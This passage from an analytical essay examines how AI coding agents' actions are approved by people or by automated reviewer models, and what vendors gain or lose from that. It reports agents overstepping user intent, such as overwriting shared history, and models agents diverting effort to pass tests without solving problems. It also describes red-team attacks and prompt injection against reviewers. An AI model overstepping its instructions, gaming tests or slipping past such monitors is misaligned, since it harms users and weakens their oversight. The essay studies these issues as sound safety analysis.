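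The rules did not reliably save time either. The rule-writers were 12.9 seconds faster than the first group after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Each rule-writer spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and about 31 seconds writing the rules. They would not have to write the rules again the next day, so the rules might save time over a week, but not much while most of them are set to "ask".

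Nobody in the simulation could lose any money or messages, and one scripted day is a weak test of how people behave over months, but the comparison with Claude Code is still interesting. When the simulated product made people choose rules before they had seen any prompts, 81% of their rules were to ask. Among Claude Code users, who had seen plenty of prompts, 62% had at some point told the product to stop asking. These users are mostly developers, who may differ from Yan's participants in many ways, but it may also be that people don't know how much review they want until they have had to do it. Yan suggests that products show users which actions would trigger prompts before they choose "ask", and later offer narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person.

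### Current defaults and who can change them

Claude Code now has different defaults for different kinds of session, and other vendors' agents ask about different things:

| Product | What happens if nobody changes the settings |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor | A second model reviews actions |
| Claude Code under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law | The user approves most edits, commands and network access |
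| Claude Code run by a script, with nobody present | Actions that need approval fail unless a rule or program allows them |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The user approves each new website, and confirms bookings and payments |
| Mistral AI's agent | The user approves changes, messages and deletions in outside systems |

The third row treats silence as refusal, whereas the Shanghai hospital's software treated it as approval.

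Zhong and colleagues found that other coding agents also differ in whether they ask before editing a file. Their comparison lists Claude Code among the products that ask, but such comparisons go out of date quickly.

Two developers at the same company can have different defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans, after tests in which the second model caught more dangerous commands than people did. From version 2.1.283 onward, that default applies to interactive sessions on every plan. A developer on an Enterprise plan who hasn't updated the software may still start in Manual mode while a colleague who has updated starts in auto mode.

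People who had already set another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code asked many of them once whether they wanted to switch. The new default, auto mode, applied only to people who had never chosen a starting mode, who are also the least likely to change it back. Besides affecting permission prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

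A user can change the mode for one session or for all future ones. A project's settings file overrides the user's own, so a team can make everyone start with a plan when working on the shop's payment code from a terminal. A project file can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so a project downloaded from a stranger can't use them to switch off the user's prompts. A project file can still select the mode that accepts file edits without asking.

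Administrators have final control over which modes are available. They can set a starting mode for the whole organization, as Garner Health did when it gave all 550 employees auto mode, or make auto mode unavailable. If an administrator turns it off while someone is working, the session leaves auto mode as soon as the new setting arrives, and the user goes back to answering prompts. Administrators who disable auto mode should check how many developers respond by allowing every Python command.

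## Handing approval to a second model

In auto mode, when the agent proposes to run a script on the shop's database, a second model decides whether to allow it, and the developer sees no permission prompt. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and each check costs far less than a developer's time. But it has to infer from the conversation what the developer wanted, which a developer reviewing the script would already know.

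### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes these decisions in a fixed order. It first checks for a standing rule that matches the action. A rule that forbids the action blocks it, a rule to ask prompts the user even in auto mode, and a narrow rule that allows the action usually lets it run. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that covers any Python command, because they would let some of the riskiest actions skip review. If no rule matches, the agent can generally read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the second model.

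Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder because developers can check them later through version control. Auto mode therefore leaves some of the checking to developers, who may not read the diff.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, following instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. When Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

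The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. It might detect that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but treat the user's remark "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission. The main advantage of having the user review the command is that they know what they meant, but this only helps if they read the approval prompt.

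Anthropic designed the reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Withholding the explanations keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something. Adding both made the reviewer do worse on Anthropic's collection of real cases. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

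The reviewer should also enforce limits that the user sets in conversation, even on actions it would normally allow. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so they may be lost when Claude Code summarizes a long session. A standing rule that forbids the action isn't lost this way.

### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project and run local commands but can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second model reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly to go beyond those limits. OpenAI calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

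| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most shell commands, and edits outside the project | Mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its tools |
| After a block | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The same |
| After repeated blocks | Manual prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
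| If the user disagrees | The user can approve the blocked action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the model reviews again |

The difference in the first row affects a command that deletes files inside the project. Claude Code would normally send it to the reviewer, while Codex may run it without review because the command stays inside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, of which the reviewer model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

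The reviewer approved 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Anthropic took as a sign that people were clicking reflexively. Approval rates are a poor measure of a model's judgment, as they are of a person's attention. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

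In August 2026, Anthropic compared its reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

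Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If a person had also checked everything the model allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the person would again have had to read nearly every prompt.

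The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the gap between people and the model, because testers missed about five commands in six even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

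Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to justify the new default. The testers were not working on their own projects and would not have lost any data or customers through a bad approval. Developers would probably be more careful with a live shop. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode, so the study's setting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

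The experiment also didn't count false blocks, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The low rate of false blocks in Anthropic's earlier test suggests that auto mode doesn't block indiscriminately, but that test used different actions and an earlier version of the reviewer.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while many harmful commands in real use are harder to recognize. *Shall We Approve?* found that reviewers judging only a command's text often miss harm in the code it runs.

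The biggest limitation is that the testers were answering the ordinary permission prompt, one of many that look alike. People did much better in other experiments. In Yan's simulation, people who had to review every action read plain descriptions of what the agent wanted to do, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Students in a study by Vance and colleagues initially rejected 87% of the app permissions they had learned to refuse. In both experiments, more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, which makes paying attention much more rewarding than when only one prompt in dozens should be refused.

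Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that auto mode catches more obvious dangers than the prompts it replaced. It doesn't show how auto mode would compare with a product that asked people to approve only serious actions, five times a day, and told them what would happen. A fairer experiment would include that product as a third group, have developers work on code they cared about, and count the harmless actions each kind of reviewer blocked.

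### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and kept to those its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

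At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people doing their own work, where the losses mattered to them.

But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions contain serious harm in each mode, and the systems flag all of them. If the systems also flag 149 harmless sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 407 per 10,000 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The true difference could also be larger than the published one. Measuring it would require the harm rate among all sessions, or among a random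 sample of them.

Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some developers switch to manual approval for work on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them better. Anthropic could reduce this problem by comparing sessions on similar tasks, or avoid it by assigning the starting mode at random.

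### The case for the change

For many users, the alternative to auto mode was no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where some users gave the agent full access, allowed every command that began with "python", or approved commands they did not understand. The blogger thezvi likewise wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking.

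If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions went unchecked, flawless human review of the rest would have stopped only 75% of those actions. Auto mode stopped 83% of the real cases in Anthropic's early test and 89% of the planted commands in the later experiment. On these figures, a product in which everyone used auto mode would stop more dangerous actions than one in which a flawless human reviewer checked three quarters of sessions.

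This is a stronger argument for offering auto mode than for making it the default, because the new default mainly switched people who were still getting approval prompts. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it called the feature "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Still, many users who were getting prompts had probably written broad rules that let most shell commands through. Auto mode ignores those rules, so the new default adds a check for these users. It may also keep new users from eventually switching to full auto-approve, which became more common with experience under the old default. Users who did read their prompts could lose the most from the change, but they can switch back if they notice it.

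### What automated review costs

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might slightly increase token use, cost and delay. Each review sends part of the conversation to a model along with the proposed action. If that comes to 10,000 tokens, at the $2 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first-stage answer costs about two cents, or a fifth of a cent if the text is already in the prompt cache. (The default reviewer is the older Sonnet 5, so this is only a rough guide.)

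In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and Team plans for these reviews, which also stopped counting toward their usage limits (Anthropic, 2026). In September, it began moving reviews for Enterprise and API customers to its own servers, also at no charge. Some setups can still fall back to reviews that the customer pays for, and Claude Code warns users about this. Before these changes, manual approval was slightly cheaper for customers. Now the price is mostly the same either way, but manual approval still takes the user's time.

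That time is worth far more than the tokens. In *Shall We Approve?*, the researchers' own automated reviewer cost about two cents for a whole task. At the $90 an hour assumed earlier, the prices compare as follows:

| Check | Cost | Developer time worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Automated approval, one whole test task | $0.02 | 0.8 seconds |
| A person reading one prompt quickly | $0.125 | 5 seconds |
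| A person reading one prompt carefully | $0.75 | 30 seconds |
| Anthropic's separate code review service, one review | $15 to $25 | 10 to 17 minutes |

The cost gap is even wider per harmful command caught. If one action in a thousand is harmful, human review of 1,000 prompts at five seconds each costs $125. At the testers' catch rate, that comes to about $920 for each harmful command stopped. A model that costs two cents per review and catches 89% would stop one for about $22. At the false-block rate in Anthropic's early test, it would also block about four harmless actions for each harmful one it stopped, but the agent would usually find another way to do the job.

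The reviewer model in *Shall We Approve?* also took time, typically 3.2 seconds per approval. At that rate, 100 approvals would delay the agent by a little over five minutes, but nobody would have to interrupt their own work to answer them.

Automated review of finished code is much more expensive. In Anthropic's Code Review service, several agents examine a pull request and comment on it. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, takes about 20 minutes and is not part of the subscription's included usage. A team can run it once per pull request or after every update. Reviewing each of five updates would cost $75 to $125.

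Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* reports that Copilot's code review uses both credits and minutes on GitHub's servers, while Codex's counts against the user's normal allowance.

Anthropic's service never approves or blocks a change, so a person still has to decide. A $20 review pays for itself if it saves that person about 13 minutes. If they read the whole change anyway, the review is worth paying for only if it finds faults they would have missed. Catching one fault costing $500 in every 25 changes would cover the cost.

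People can also start to ignore an automated reviewer's comments, as they do other alerts. OpenAI accepted a code reviewer that catches slightly fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users give up on a tool that is slow or noisy.

### What people still decide

With an automated reviewer, people answer fewer requests, but those they do answer are more likely to matter. In OpenAI's sample, the agent stopped for a person three times in 10,000 actions. Someone who sees so few requests has more time for each one but may have lost track of what the agent was doing.

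People may still approve actions they should reject. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions that the model referred to them. If a product sends every suspicious action straight to the user, careless approvals can let through many of the actions the reviewer caught. Claude Code and Codex reduce this risk by having the agent look for a safer route first.

People also still review sensitive work themselves. Anthropic recommends that users do so for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from three of the company's customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each review that Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer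 at Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. But their choices fit the break-even condition, because they save their attention for actions where L is large or where they would need someone else to undo a mistake.

This requires the user to recognize sensitive work before it starts. The developer fixing the payment page may not expect the agent to touch the database. A standing rule that the agent must ask before running database commands would help, but the agent can still run a script that changes the database indirectly. Denying the agent the live database's password would be safer.

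Agents may also become harder to monitor as they improve, so a reviewer's catch rate on today's agents may not hold for later ones.

If the agent deletes the customer table in auto mode, the shop still has to answer to its customers, even if no person saw the command. As the engineer at Gusto put it, "you're still responsible for what happens." People who no longer approve each action therefore have to limit what the agent can reach and keep backups beforehand, and read what it did afterwards.

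## What vendors gain and lose when people review less

When an agent's mistake costs the shop its customer table, the vendor may lose nothing, or it may lose the shop's business and face a legal claim. A vendor can therefore gain from dropping a check that its customer ought to keep. How much it gains depends on what it charges for:

| What the customer pays for | A check that finds nothing | A check that leads to a correction | Less human time spent on each task |
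|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Hardly affects the vendor | The vendor sells more tokens | The vendor can sell many more tasks |
| Seats with a usage limit | Doesn't affect the vendor | The vendor pays for the computing and earns nothing extra until the user reaches the limit | The vendor's costs rise, but some users upgrade |
| Completed results | Doesn't affect the vendor unless a person takes over the case | The vendor may lose its fee | The vendor earns more if fewer cases go to a person |

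### Tokens and seats

In the earlier example of a long run on Claude Opus 4.8, each correction added about $0.75 to the bill on average, and stopping the run halfway saved the customer $5.63. A token seller therefore earns more when people check runs, as long as the checks lead to at least seven or eight corrections for every run they stop.

Vendors probably keep most of that extra income after paying for computing. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. In its filing, it reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year and a cost of $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Serving tokens therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so a $0.75 correction would leave about $0.64 before research and other costs.

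But a token seller can gain much more if each task needs less of a person's time. In the earlier case, agents work for 4.3 minutes and then need 1.5 minutes of attention, so a person who does nothing else can handle 40 runs an hour. If each run needs only 45 seconds of attention, the same person can handle 80, and token sales double as long as there is enough useful work to do. By comparison, adding six corrections to the Opus run raised the bill by only 51%.

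A vendor that sells seats with a usage limit has already been paid when the agent runs. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of list price, the Opus run would cost the vendor $1.31 and the six corrections another $0.68, while a developer reading a diff costs it nothing. In the short run, the vendor profits most from customers who pay every month and use the agent slowly. It still needs them to find the product worth renewing, and the heaviest users may buy a larger plan.

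### What counts as a resolved case

With outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for a completed result, however many tokens the agent used. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges businesses $0.99 when its agent Fin resolves a conversation. Intercom's head of pricing says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that the company considered charging by the seat or by use, but decided that Fin's value came from the outcome.

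According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a conversation counts as resolved if the person leaves without asking for more help, even if nobody confirms that the answer was right. Intercom assumes the person has left after 24 hours of silence, unless the silence follows a clarifying question. It cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation for further help. But if someone gets a useless answer and leaves in frustration, the business pays unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human.

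Suppose Fin gets one answer in five wrong, half of the people with a wrong answer give up silently, and everyone with a right answer is satisfied. Out of 100 answers, Intercom charges for 90, ten of them wrong. The business pays $9.90 for those ten wrong answers and may lose some of the customers who received them.

A business may still have to pay for Fin's answer when an employee steps in. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that, for businesses using Fin inside Intercom's own software, a conversation still counts as resolved if Fin has answered, the customer hasn't asked for more help, and an employee then takes over or closes it. Here human review costs Intercom nothing, while the business pays for both the answer and the employee's time.

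Intercom earns nothing when a customer asks for a person, including on phone calls. By itself, this rule would give Intercom a reason to keep its agent answering when it should hand over. Intercom has partly removed that incentive by also charging $0.99 for a handoff when a business has set up a procedure that ends with a person or another automated process. Intercom argues that handling a complex conversation and passing it on with its context can be the right outcome for the business.

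Whether a handoff is billed depends on where the business writes the rule that triggers it. Suppose the business wants a person to check every refund above $100. Each handoff costs $0.99 if the rule is in the refund procedure and nothing if it is in the general escalation settings. For 50 such refunds a month, the difference is $49.50, which is small compared with the cost of the employees who check them.

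The price gap is larger for sales work. Fin charges $9.99 for a prospect who meets the business's criteria, even if a salesperson then takes over, and $0.99 for one who doesn't. Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin classifies a doubtful prospect as meeting the criteria. Businesses can look up the conversations behind each charge and check a sample for such errors.

### Does auto mode make developers 25% more productive?

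Vendors advertise extra output more than any other benefit. Anthropic says that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It attributes the increase to agents working longer without interruption, but it didn't publish its method or say how it accounted for differences between people who adopt auto mode and people who don't.

Those differences could produce the whole figure. Heavy users see the most permission prompts, so they have the most reason to switch to auto mode. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a month, light users ship five, and auto mode has no effect on output. If heavy users make up 75% of the people in auto mode and 40% of everyone else, people in auto mode average 8.75 pull requests and everyone else averages 7, a gap of 25%.

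Auto mode probably has some real effect, since an agent that would have waited 20 minutes for an approval can use that time to work. But in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, most of the waiting came after the agent had finished a request, and auto mode doesn't change that. (Some of those developers may already have turned their prompts off.)

The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because developers can split the same change into more of them. Someone still has to review each one. If a team ships 25% more pull requests and its reviewers have no extra time, they have an average of 20% less time for each.

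Anthropic could test the effect with its own records. On August 14, it made auto mode the default for Team customers, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. It could compare how output changed in the two groups over the following weeks, counting everyone on each plan whether or not they used auto mode, so that heavy users couldn't distort the result by choosing the new mode. The comparison should also count changes that teams later had to undo, because a faster agent that creates more repair work may not save anything.

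### What a failure costs the vendor

Usage pricing makes it easy for an unhappy customer to leave. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that whether or not customers use its models.

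A small increase in the share of customers who leave can cancel the gain from extra use. Suppose a customer spends $100,000 a year and one customer in ten leaves each year, so the average customer stays ten years and brings in $1 million. If less review raises spending by 25% but more than 12.5% of customers leave each year, the average customer brings in less than $1 million. A vendor that cared only about next year's revenue would accept losing a fifth of its customers for the same 25% increase.

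That threat works only if customers connect the damage to the product and can leave. A company that finds a fault months later may blame the developer who approved the change, or may be bound by a contract.

Legal claims are another possible cost. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing mentions product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that an earlier draft warned of customer claims over agents that run for days with deep access to customers' systems.

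Anthropic's contracts limit what it owes in such cases, but the company told investors that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" for the actions of autonomous agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the law hasn't settled whether an agent's action counts as a product or a service, or when that action binds the person who deployed the agent. For example, if an agent booking a restaurant table commits to a non-refundable deposit, a court might have to decide whether the diner agreed to it.

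Vendors' terms tend to make the customer responsible for review. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate output, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic has emphasized that investment recommendations, client messages and other regulated work in its product for financial advisers still need human review and approval, Almazora reports. It recommends a plan with audit logs for this work. Such terms don't make review easier, and a developer can be responsible for a command that was hidden by default.

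It is unclear how far courts and regulators will accept this. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested in September 2026 that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw. The FTC has since demanded information from Anthropic about product safety, privacy and consumer protection. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents.

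The earlier break-even condition can be rewritten from the vendor's side. Dropping a check pays for the vendor when

g > p × Δd × (v × L + B)

where g is what the vendor gains per action, p the chance that the action is harmful, Δd the fall in the catch rate, L the loss, v the share of it that the vendor pays, and B the business it loses afterwards.

Suppose one action in a thousand would cause a $10,000 loss, and dropping the check lowers the share of harmful actions caught by 50 percentage points. Dropping it then adds $5 to the expected loss per action, so a user should be willing to spend $0.75 on the check. If the vendor gains $0.10 per action by dropping the check, pays 1% of losses and loses no business, it comes out ahead, because its share of the added losses is $0.05 per action. If each additional missed harmful action also costs the vendor $1,000 in future business, dropping the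 check costs it $0.55 per action, and it should keep the check. In this example, the risk of losing business protects the user more than liability does.

Neither may be enough for the largest losses. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also listed a serious incident at another company as a risk to its own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If one vendor's failure also hurts its competitors, each vendor has less reason to pay for prevention than the industry as a whole does.

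### Two models of unchecked agents

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly find it rational to deploy agents without verifying their work. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the work falls more slowly, because people need time and experience to judge it and sometimes have to wait for its results. Agents can therefore do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check. Competition pushes firms to use them anyway, since the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk.

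Suppose a job is worth $60 to a firm and a human check costs $40. The agent makes an error on 5% of jobs. Each error does $2,000 of damage, and the firm bears a tenth of that. A check prevents all of the damage.

| Expected gain from the job | Agent costs $50 | Agent costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm, without a check | $0 | $45 |
| To the firm, with a check | −$30 | $15 |
| To everyone, without a check | −$90 | −$45 |
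| To everyone, with a check | −$30 | $15 |

The firm has no reason to use the agent while it is expensive. Once the price falls, the firm uses the agent without checking its work, even though the firm and everyone else, taken together, would be better off with a check. This happens only because the firm doesn't have to pay for all the damage. If it did, it would lose $45 by skipping the check and gain $15 by making it.

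Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which agents are taking over, while senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two systems may miss the same errors.

The evidence on automated reviewers weakens that last warning. In Anthropic's experiment, a human check would have added little to the automated one. Better product design can also shorten human review, since a list of what a command changed takes less time to judge than the script behind it. The warning is stronger for work whose faults take months to appear, because neither a model nor a better display can provide the missing information.

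Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, reaches a more mixed conclusion. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, studies agents that divert computing capacity from their owner's work to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work, a, and diversion, b, to get the highest total of

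m(X) × profit(a) + f(b)

Here f(b) is the agent's score from the unauthorized task and X is the total amount of diversion in the economy. The term m(X) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for a common loss, meaning one that hits all of them:

m(X) = 1 − q(X) × (1 − ρ)

where q is the probability of that loss and ρ the fraction of output that survives it.

Market prices curb diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have fewer useful AI services for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make additional useful AI work more profitable. This gives the agent a reason to divert less, because profit counts in its total.

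Shared risk works in the opposite direction. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, which lowers expected profit but leaves the agent's score unchanged. If the loss would destroy half of output and its probability rises from 2% to 20%, the expected share of output that survives, m, falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Useful work is then worth about 9% less to the agent, while diversion is worth as much as before, so the agent has more reason to divert. This feedback can be strong enough for the same economy to settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

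In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. If all firms verify more while keeping the same AI capacity, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement, and people may not end up better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help everyone, because it reduces the shared risk without reducing useful production.

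The models differ because they make different assumptions about what goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues assume that human time limits verification and that firms skip it because others bear the damage. Pinter assumes that owners can buy verification and that the agent responds to wages and profits. That response makes more verification less valuable than it first appears, but only for agents that weigh profit against some other goal. Lower wages would not stop an agent from misreading a command and deleting the customer table, and Pinter's definition of diverting capacity excludes such honest failures.

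The argument by Catalini and colleagues is therefore the better guide to the ordinary mistakes that most reviewers look for. Pinter's model is more useful for deliberate misbehavior by many agents at once, but its parameters are uncertain. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates, which are only informed guesses, implied little diversion and little added danger from shared risk.

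In both models, damage to other people is the main reason why private decisions about verification can go wrong.

### Do vendors profit from weak oversight?

Anthropic first made auto mode the default on its subscription plans, where longer runs raise its costs before they raise its income. Customers who pay by the token would have brought in more money immediately, but they had to wait, which Anthropic said gave administrators time to review the change. This order suggests that vendors don't remove permission prompts simply to sell more tokens. Anthropic could still have expected to profit eventually, since subscribers who reach their limits may pay for more.

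Anthropic also provides automated review for free and doesn't bill for the time an agent spends waiting for a person. Neither policy is strong evidence of good intentions. Billing for waiting time would bring in very little. A company that cared only about revenue might also offer free automated review, because it removes a reason to turn down auto mode, which lets agents run for longer.

Falling prices are harder to reconcile with the claim. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers would have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. If a vendor made runs needlessly long, its customers might switch to cheaper competitors or use less to stay within budget. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The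 Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have already cut back because of usage costs.

Customers ask for fewer interruptions, and Gusto adopted auto mode for this reason. A team at Adobe uses it to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. These companies wanted fewer prompts but kept some human review at the end. But vendors hear from both engineers and their employers, and an engineer who finds prompts annoying may want less review than the employer does, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

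Vendors can also earn money from review. Anthropic's automated code review costs more per pull request than the entire long Opus run. A vendor that sells such a service profits when customers worry about the quality of their agents' work.

A vendor that charges for use gains from anything that reduces the human time each task needs, including clearer requests, safe test environments, accurate automated reviewers and careless approval. The claim that vendors profit from weak oversight is therefore too broad. The vendor's sales figures don't distinguish careless approval from the other three until something goes wrong, and not even then if the harm falls on someone else.

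The benefits of prevention are also hard to see in a company's accounts. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft filing that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It has some freedom to spend the money anyway because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that this status requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That requirement doesn't determine how much revenue it should give up for a safer default.

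### Publishing how many errors reviewers catch

Customers could reward vendors for effective review if they could compare it across products. Vendors could publish the share of planted errors that people and automated reviewers catch in their products, and the share of harmless actions those reviewers block. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people shows that this is practical, but customers need the same test for every product, and someone other than the vendor should choose the errors.

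Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode by inserting dangerous actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer against the attacks it was shown, and Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are more convincing because a vendor can learn to pass a test it already knows.

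Comparisons that a vendor pays for need more caution. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Codex's Auto-review. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. Even with no successful attack in 72 scenarios, about 4% of all such scenarios could still be dangerous. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

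A company can run a similar test on its own staff, just as many companies already send employees fake phishing emails. It could occasionally show a developer a dangerous-looking request that does nothing if approved. The share of these requests that developers reject would show whether the company's permission prompts are worth the time they take.

### Contracts and administrator controls

A contract can make the vendor pay for skipping review. Under Fin's standard terms for customer queries, Intercom never earns less from an answer than from an unbilled handoff, however unsure Fin is. Suppose a contract instead paid $0.99 for a right answer and nothing for a handoff, and charged the vendor $5 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering pays only when

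0.99 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

or when p is above 83%. If the contract also paid $0.50 for each handoff, the threshold would rise to 92%. Someone has to find the wrong answers, of course. If the business checks one answer in ten, the penalty has to be $50 to have the same effect.

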